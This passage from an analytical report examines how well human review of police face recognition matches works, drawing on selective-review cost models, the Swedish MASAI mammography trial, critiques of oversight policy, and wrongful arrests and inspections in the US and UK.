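A hypothetical police force prices a review at £10, a lost true match at £200 and a wrongful arrest at £10,000. Its second reviewers perform like Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers did on difficult pairs, stopping 79% of false matches and 33% of true ones, whatever the first reviewer thought. A second review is then worthwhile if the chance that the match is false is above about 1%. If the only harm from a false match is a needless conversation in the street, which the force prices at £200, that cut-off rises to 34%.

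Suppose a first reviewer has accepted 1,000 matches, each of which would lead to an arrest, and 40 are false. The force sorts the matches into three groups by estimated risk. All figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Risk of error | Matches | False matches | Harm a second review prevents | Cost of a second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5%) | 800 | 4 | £31,600 | £60,500 |
| Medium (8%) | 150 | 12 | £94,800 | £10,600 |
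| High (48%) | 50 | 24 | £189,600 | £2,200 |

The rule sends the medium and high groups to a second reviewer, who stops about 28 of the 40 false matches and rejects 54 true ones. A second review of all 1,000 would stop about 32 false matches but reject 317 true ones. Selective review therefore stops most of the false matches that a full second review would, with a fifth of the work and far fewer true matches rejected.

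Whoever sets the prices largely decides the result. A force that valued a wrongful arrest at £1,000 would get a cut-off of about 9% and leave the medium group with one reviewer. The force pays for the reviewers' labour, while the arrested person bears most of the harm, so the force has a reason to undervalue wrongful arrests. A legislature or regulator could set the value instead.

### When the risk estimate is wrong

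The example assumes that the force sorts its matches correctly. Sorting by similarity score, the obvious method, can fail because the false matches that pass a strict threshold are mostly lookalikes with high scores. A filter that treats high scores as safe sends these lookalikes to a single reviewer, who is also more likely to wrongly accept them.

Suppose 16 of the 36 false matches in the medium and high groups were lookalikes that the software had scored highly, so that they ended up in the low group. That group would then contain 20 false matches, and its true error rate would be about 2.5%. The rule would call for a second review of the whole group, but the force would still believe the risk was 0.5%. Selective review would stop only about 16 of the 40 false matches, half as many as a second review of everyone. (Both figures are generous, because a second reviewer would find the lookalikes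 hard too.)

The chance that a match at a given score is false also depends on the size of the database. Suppose that, at a certain score, one comparison in ten million between different people produces a false match, and that the person in the image is in the database half the time. In a search of 4,000 photographs, fewer than one reported match in 1,000 would be false. In a search of ten million, the force could expect an average of one false match per search, so about two in three reported matches would be false. A cut-off based on the score alone would treat both searches alike.

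Risk estimates must also be well calibrated, which means that about 5% of the matches with an estimated 5% risk turn out to be false. An average can hide bad calibration for some groups. In the original example, the low group's four false matches might include three among 100 people from one ethnic group and one among the other 700. The average would still be 0.5%, but the error rate for those 100 people would be about 3%, well above the cut-off. The same could happen with blurred images if the force had calibrated its estimates on passport photographs. One precaution is to send every poor image to an expert, whatever its score.

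*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more formal way to choose cases, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. But the guarantee is an average across cases, so a system can satisfy it overall and still confidently propose the wrong person whenever there is a close lookalike.

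The random audit is meant to catch such failures, but it has to be large. If investigators check *n* matches and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). To show that the low-risk group is below the 1% cut-off, they would have to check about 300 matches and find no false ones. They would also need to check more from small groups, and to use stronger evidence, such as fingerprints or identity documents, instead of looking at the photographs again.

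### Breast screening in Sweden

Doctors have tested selective review far more thoroughly than police have. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. The software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as was usual in the region.

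The software also helped radiologists find cancers. They saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the scan without marks and could then turn on marks over suspicious areas. They were told to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

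| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

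The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found more cancers without significantly more false alarms. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release reprinted by ecancer, presented the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers than under double reading. Their confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the new method met that limit, though it may not have reduced interval cancers.

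These results are for the whole package, so they can't show that one reader is as good as two on low-risk scans. Removing a reader does not find more cancers, so the gain in detection probably came from the software's marks, its scores and the instruction to call back the riskiest 1%. That gain may have offset cancers missed because there was no second reader.

Software can also misjudge which scans are safe. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. In the trial, scans with lower scores got one reader. Some of the interval cancers with lower scores weren't yet visible, so a second reader could not have found them all. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared this version with a newer one, which gave the top score to more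 of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers. The update mainly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Lookalikes may pose the same problem for face recognition.

A low-risk label may also make the single reader less careful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German screening programme spent less time on scans that the software had tagged as normal. This saves time if the tag is right, but a wrongly tagged scan gets only one reading, and a hurried one.

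Cutting a large share of readings may not free much staff time. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that halving the readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, the roughly 48,000 readings avoided in Sweden would have taken 400 to 800 hours. Police would save more time per case if a careful face comparison takes longer, but they have far fewer cases.

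The trial's lessons for identification are limited, partly because errors are easier to discover in cancer screening. Biopsies show whether the women called back have cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Police have no comparable record of wanted people whom a reviewer failed to recognise, and they may learn of a false match only after months of legal proceedings, if at all.

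The readers were also specialists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and nobody with two years or less was allowed to read a scan alone. An officer who checks face matches as a small part of the job may be a much weaker sole reviewer.

The second reader also has a different purpose in each setting. Screening programmes use two radiologists mainly to avoid missing cancers, since one may spot what the other overlooked. Under a two-confirmation rule for face matches, the second person is there mainly to reject false matches. MASAI therefore tested dropping a safeguard against missed cases, while police would be dropping one against false accusations.

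The trial didn't record ethnicity, so it can't show whether the risk scores worked equally well for every group. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* applied a similar triage retrospectively to 306,839 mammograms and broke down the results by age, breast density and ethnicity. Overall, the triage reduced the workload by an estimated 39.6% and found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.1 under double reading.

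Police could use the trial's method even if its results don't apply to them. They could randomly assign matches to selective review or to two reviewers, and decide in advance how many extra errors they would accept. The Swedish researchers needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. False matches can be rare too. The Perth trial produced only nine wrong alerts, so a police experiment would have to include known false matches or run for many years.

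### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. People often can't do the checking that the policies expect of them, and the policies give a false sense of security, which helps governments adopt faulty systems without fixing them. This criticism applies to selective review as well as to headcount rules and relevance-based oversight.

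The objection about legitimacy holds even if the human check works fairly well. When an agency wants to use a system that makes mistakes, promising that a person will check its output makes the system easier to defend. It also lets the vendor and the agency blame the reviewer when someone is harmed. Police face recognition is one of Green's examples. Portugal had a similar worry about the draft AI Act.

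Suppose reviewers stop 79% of false matches, but their presence persuades a city to allow ten times as many searches. About twice as many false matches would then get through as with the original number of searches and no review. If the city would have allowed the extra searches anyway, review prevents 79% of the false matches. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the government would have done without the promise of a human check.

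Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that empirical evidence supports the human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For face recognition, this would mean testing the reviewers as well as the software. Because approval comes before use, it could not catch reviewers who become careless later.

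Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed and that operators have caught system errors in some studies. They argue that oversight reduces risk under four conditions. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. An exhausted reviewer may not be in control of their attention, and a detective set on an arrest may not want to reduce the risk.

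This is a useful account of what oversight needs, but it doesn't show that police reviewers have it. An honest, alert reviewer with full power to reject a match may still not know enough to tell apart two strangers who look nearly identical. Only a test can show whether reviewers know enough, and Green also wants evidence. The remaining dispute is over who must produce that evidence and whether police may use the system in the meantime.

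*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that clicking "approve" on every decision without real judgement does not make someone an overseer. A person who monitors the system and can step in may protect people better. This supports selective review if the monitor can recognise the cases that need attention. Selective review does little for a person whom the software has mistaken for someone else with high confidence, because nothing about the match will stand out.

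Other critics want to keep human oversight but put more responsibility on the organisation. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard but disputes the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement and what overseers can know. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which is about AI agents, recommends independent review, access to records after an incident, and overseers with enough time, training and authority. An agency that accepts these demands has to do more than assign a person to sign off at the end, though someone still has to check that it does.

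### From checklists to measured performance

Regulators can check human oversight in ways that range from cheap and superficial to expensive and informative. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of how well people actually oversee a system.

A checklist turns the law into questions that an auditor can answer from documents or a short inspection, such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question about whether overseers are "adequately trained to recognise these risks". Such questions can expose missing safeguards but don't measure how well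 people use them.

A longer checklist may not be the answer. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could add endless items, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. Without concrete standards, an organisation can also defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best available.

In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correctly override its errors. Researchers can also compare displays, training or working conditions. Langer and colleagues warn that such tests take money and expertise, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running a performance test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

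The table sets out what a regulator could measure under each kind of rule.

| Rule | From records | By testing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount rule | whether two different people confirmed each match before police acted, and how often they disagreed | how many known false matches both reviewers accept |
| Relevance-based oversight | whether police wrote their criteria in advance and followed them | how many false matches get through, and how many true ones reviewers reject, at each level of risk |
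| Selective review | who set the cut-off, and whether police followed it | whether estimated risks match actual error rates, including for each group and image quality |

To test a two-person rule, the regulator could give both reviewers the same 100 known false matches. If each accepts 21 and their errors are unrelated, they should accept about four of the same matches. If they accept 13 of the same matches instead, their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, and the second reviewer adds only half the expected protection.

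Small tests would give a regulator little evidence to act on. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted false matches could have a true success rate from about 58% to 92%, and for one who catches 79 of 100, the range is still about 70% to 86%. A small force could spread the test over several months or combine its reviewers' results, but combined results could hide one person who approves everything. The test also needs true matches, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting every pair.

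Langer and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat tests, but they mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. For face recognition, an update is a strong reason to test again, because the new algorithm may mix up different people than the old one did. The regulator would need new test pairs drawn from the updated software's false matches.

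## What police records show about human checks

Police forces have seldom tested their reviewers with known false matches, so most of the evidence on human checks in practice comes from mistaken arrests and inspections. A mistaken arrest can show which step failed: the image, the comparison, the witness line-up, the search for other evidence or a judge's approval. Press reports and lawsuits often omit how many people compared the photographs, so they are better evidence of whether police corroborated a match than of how many people reviewed it.

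### Mistaken arrests in Florida and North Dakota

In August 2024, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, wrongly arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's restaurant. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that an investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, had run grainy surveillance images through face recognition software, which flagged Dillon, who lived and worked 300 miles away. At least two people handled the result, the investigator who ran the search and the officer who made the arrest, but Reason does not report whether either compared the faces closely.

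The database belongs to a third agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. It holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, and 221 agencies can search it. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search of 40 million photographs would return about 40 false matches. Convincing lookalikes who live hundreds of miles from the crime are therefore to be expected, and a detective can easily spot one by checking the candidate's address.

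Dillon sued with the support of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the Pinellas office, one of the defendants, replied that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. The office blamed the arresting officer, called the case "a people problem" and cited an agreement that requires Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they use the system. The office has an interest in blaming somebody else, but if its account is right, a training requirement and a rule on independent investigation were in place and did not prevent the arrest.

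The sheriff of Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, took a similar view of the Dillon case. In 2025, he said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The sheriff's office was later responsible for the arrest of Jalil Richardson.

In April 2025, a man bought a car in a Jacksonville car park and found out it was stolen. Investigators ran footage of the seller through the software, which returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. Richardson told a local television station that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

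Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and the witness's brother. The sheriff's office disputes that face recognition was the deciding factor. Richardson alleges that the officer who oversaw the result "just automatically put a warrant out for my arrest", without finding out whether he had been in Florida.

An American judge or magistrate normally has to approve an arrest warrant, which adds another human check. But the judge relies on what the police put in the application and does not usually examine the faces. If the police leave out that the suspect's name came from a face search, or that he lives in another state, the judge has little reason to object. Neither Reason nor Biometric Update reports what police told the judge about Richardson.

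A third Jacksonville case became public about three months after Dillon sued. An undercover officer had posed as a 13-year-old girl on a dating app and received two photographs from a man who wanted to meet her. Police ran a search using the photographs and arrested a supermarket assistant manager, reportedly based on the match alone. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children. The sender was a known sex offender who had copied the photographs from the manager's Facebook page.

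In this case, the software correctly identified the man in the photographs. Ten expert examiners working separately should all have confirmed the match, even though he was innocent. Police could clear him only with evidence of who controlled the account. A rule on how many people review a match, or how well they review it, cannot prevent this kind of mistake.

Biometric Update also mentions a Tennessee woman who had never been to Minnesota when police there obtained a warrant for her. She is probably Angela Lipps, whose case came from Fargo, North Dakota, on the Minnesota border. The article attributes the warrant to the same failure to investigate further after a match, but does not specify how many people reviewed it.

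### Line-ups built around a lookalike

A line-up can be a useful test if police found the suspect without a face search, for instance because he had used the victim's bank card. An innocent suspect found this way will resemble the offender only by chance. But a face search selects people because they resemble the offender, so a witness's good memory of the offender's face may lead them to choose an innocent man.

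The other photographs in the line-up can make this worse. They show "fillers", people police know to be innocent and choose because they resemble the suspect. Dillon points out in the lawsuit that when the suspect is a false match, police have chosen fillers who look like him rather than like the offender. The suspect will probably resemble the offender more than any of the fillers do.

An example with invented figures shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt to 86%. If any innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit and witnesses pick such a suspect 50% of the time, being picked raises the chance only to 55%.

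A second witness adds less evidence than it might seem. Even if the witness and his brother both picked Richardson, the same resemblance could have misled them both, just as a close lookalike can mislead two reviewers.

Sometimes the witness has not seen the offender in person. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a shop. According to his lawsuit, a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video picked him from a photo line-up. She was in effect another reviewer, without training, who compared his photograph with the footage that had produced the match.

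Police could make such line-ups fairer by choosing fillers from the same candidate list, after confirming that those people could not have committed the crime. Every face would then resemble the offender, and a witness responding only to resemblance would often pick a filler. This would expose some mistaken choices, but evidence such as Richardson's time cards would still be much stronger, because it doesn't depend on what anyone looks like.

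### Detroit before and after the settlement

Detroit police began using face recognition in 2017 and adopted their first policy on it in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). The policy allows searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and bars arrests based solely on a match. Detroit police misidentified two men in 2019, Williams and Michael Oliver. The policy would have ruled out the search that led to Williams, which was for a shop thief, but police ran that search before they adopted the policy. They still arrested him in January 2020. A new policy therefore protects existing suspects only if police also review old leads.

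The arrest of Porcha Woodruff in 2023 is a better test of the policy. Police suspected her of robbery and carjacking, offences for which the policy permitted a search. They held her in a cell for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant. She alleges in her lawsuit that the victim had picked her from a photo line-up after the search. If police counted that choice as further evidence, they could claim that the match was not the sole basis for the arrest. They could have checked the match without any skill in comparing faces by asking the victim whether the woman who robbed him was heavily pregnant.

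Woodruff's arrest also counts against a headcount rule only if two examiners confirmed the match, since the second would then have failed to stop the error. Biometric Update's summary of the policy does not mention a second examiner, and if only one checked her photograph, the case is no evidence of what a second might have done.

The 2024 settlement with Williams requires evidence beyond the match and the resulting line-up. The number of searches fell sharply around that time.

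| Year | Searches | Change in policy or known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 | |
| 2023 | 100 | Woodruff's arrest |
| 2024 | 28 | settlement with Williams |
| 2025 | 9 | one search produced a lead |

Biometric Update attributes part of the decline to the settlement and the changes in procedure that followed. This is plausible, since detectives have less reason to run a search if they can't use the result without other evidence. But searches had already fallen by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, before the settlement, and Woodruff's lawsuit may also have made officers more cautious.

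Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees Detroit's police, welcomed the decline in searches and described face recognition as a last resort. Fewer searches expose fewer people to false matches, but the totals do not show whether reviewers have become better at rejecting the false matches that remain. An absence of wrongful arrests would not show this either. In 2023, there was one known wrongful arrest in 100 searches. At the same risk per search, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have had about a 69% chance of producing none.

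The single lead from nine searches in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Reviewers may have become stricter, the images may have been poor, or the offenders may not have been in the database. All nine searches were for Black men. Two of the three people Detroit police are known to have misidentified are also Black men, and the third, Woodruff, is a Black woman. Judging the quality of review would require the police to publish how many candidates reviewers rejected, how many leads later proved wrong, and what evidence exposed the errors.

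The decline may also have led detectives to miss offenders whom a search would have found, which the totals do not show. Detroit could resume frequent searches without buying new software, since an agreement with the Michigan State Police lets it use theirs. Frequent searches would test the settlement's rules on evidence much harder than 2025 did.

### The 2026 inspection in England and Wales

In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales published a report on retrospective face recognition. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces in March and April: the Metropolitan Police, the British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. A sample of this size can reveal weaknesses in practice but can't establish how often they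 lead to wrongful arrests nationally.

British retrospective searches usually involve two people, an operator and the investigating officer. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but some others did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Inspectors found a small number of cases where officers relied too heavily on the software, which "led to inappropriate investigative action".

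An investigator who believes the operator has already proved the suspect's identity is hardly a second check. The inspection also exposes a weakness in relevance-based oversight, because some of the people required to corroborate matches did not know about that duty. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that less experienced investigators, whose understanding was often weaker, were more likely to request searches.

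Trained users of the Police National Database had gaps in their knowledge too. The Home Office surveyed 779 of them, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the previous year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

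British police request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, but the inspectorate found that forces often lacked the records to show how well they used the technology. Two forces each made over 25,000 requests between April 2025 and March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Forces must audit 1% of their files. LBC's figures for these audits come from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers.

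| Audit of retrospective searches | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required share | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Appointed an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Appointed no auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The rows add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so only 12 forces demonstrably met the requirement. Some of the 22 forces in the last row may have carried out audits without reporting them properly.

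Supporters of requiring a fixed number of verifiers argue that an auditor can easily check for two signatures. This would help only if the police force records every search and review and has an auditor with access to the files. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, warns that without such records a person could become a suspect with no documented reason.

Even audits that fully complied with the requirement would find few rare errors. If ten of 300,000 searches led to wrongful arrests, a random 1% sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Auditors would find more of these errors if they examined every search that led to an arrest, along with a random sample of the rest.

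The inspectorate also reviewed a change in the database's threshold. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches. The chiefs' council informed chief constables of the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after operational staff complained.

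This decision left reviewers and investigators with more false matches to catch. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch cites two British cases as wrongful arrests. Police held Alvi Choudhury for nine hours, and the case of a roofer from Harlesden in London went to court. Big Brother Watch does not say who reviewed either match.

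The report makes 16 recommendations. Every force should have a policy on retrospective searches by 30 June 2027. By the same date, officials should review the audit requirements, and the College of Policing should review training for database users and add guidance to the national programme for investigators. The Home Office should also consider new legislation and a statutory code of practice. By the end of 2027, the government should set up independent oversight of all police face recognition, and police should collect data on outcomes. None of the recommendations that Biometric Update describes would set a minimum number of reviewers.

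HMICFRS's press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls retrospective search a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately. One benefit it describes is that officers can identify a suspect without circulating the person's picture through the media. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a true match may therefore also cause harm if police then publish the image.

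### Live recognition and the planned British law

Live deployments have better published figures. The Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 live alerts in the year to September 2025, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. About one alert in 208 was wrong, compared with one in 32 in Western Australia. A reviewer in London could therefore work for weeks without seeing a false match, and experiments suggest that people lean towards answering "same" when false matches are rare.

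The cameras led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of correct alerts. Police may put people on a watchlist without having grounds to arrest them, so an alert that led to no arrest was not necessarily useless or rejected by officers. The totals do not show how many of the ten wrong alerts officers caught by comparing images and how many by talking to the person.

Much less data is available for the rest of the country. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition by March 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has acknowledged keeping no central record of the resulting arrests or convictions. Records from several other forces suggest perhaps a few dozen arrests in the period when London had 962.

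In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras that staff monitored remotely while officers in the street made the stops. This arrangement resembles Portugal's suggestion during the AI Act negotiations that one of the two verifiers should see the person in the field. The force announced that the cameras had scanned almost half a million faces and issued one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* says nobody outside the force can verify this claim because the force has not released the full evaluation.

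The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited the Metropolitan Police and found more problems with retrospective facial recognition searches than with live ones. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the audit made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches and 11 on live ones, and that all three marked urgent concerned retrospective searches. The audit still rated both uses as offering "reasonable" assurance. For live recognition, it found that the force did not refresh staff training or officially record who had completed it, so an auditor cannot confirm that a reviewer was trained, however many reviewers the rules require.

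The government plans to give police use of face recognition a clearer legal basis through the Police Reform Bill. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog that could pause deployments. Police would also have to show independent evidence that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. These measures would make it harder to deploy a poor system but would not by themselves ensure that an officer checks a match properly.

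As of 17 November 2026, the government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster welcomed the plans but found that they lacked detail. He asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice and which safeguards would go into the Act instead of a code of practice. He had also seen forces run live deployments differently. In the meantime, the existing data protection rule on meaningful human involvement applies, and it doesn't set a number of reviewers.

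### What the count of wrongful arrests leaves out

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom American police had arrested since 2019 after a faulty face recognition result. The Jacksonville supermarket manager would bring the total to at least 16 if the ACLU had not already counted him, but only if the count includes arrests in which the software matched the photograph correctly.

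The total of 15 mistaken arrests does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a face recognition search. Fifteen would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests but 0.015% of 100,000. Knowing the number of searches would not be enough to calculate the rate, since many searches produce no lead and many leads produce no arrest.

The count is probably also too low. A person may never learn that police used face recognition, or may plead guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail. Cases are more likely to become known when the person has a strong alibi, as Richardson did, and finds a lawyer or a reporter. Someone who lived near the crime and had no record of where they were would find it harder to prove the mistake. The known cases may therefore make wrongful matches look easier to disprove than they usually are.

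The known wrongful arrests are also all cases in which human checks failed. When a reviewer rejects a lookalike, or a detective telephones an employer and drops a lead, nobody is arrested and there is usually no lawsuit or news report. A hundred known wrongful arrests could mean that reviewers caught nearly every error in a vast number of searches, or that they caught hardly any in a much smaller number. Western Australia's record of nine wrong alerts is useful because it includes errors that ended in a conversation, but police have published few comparable records of retrospective searches, where a false match is more likely to end in an arrest.
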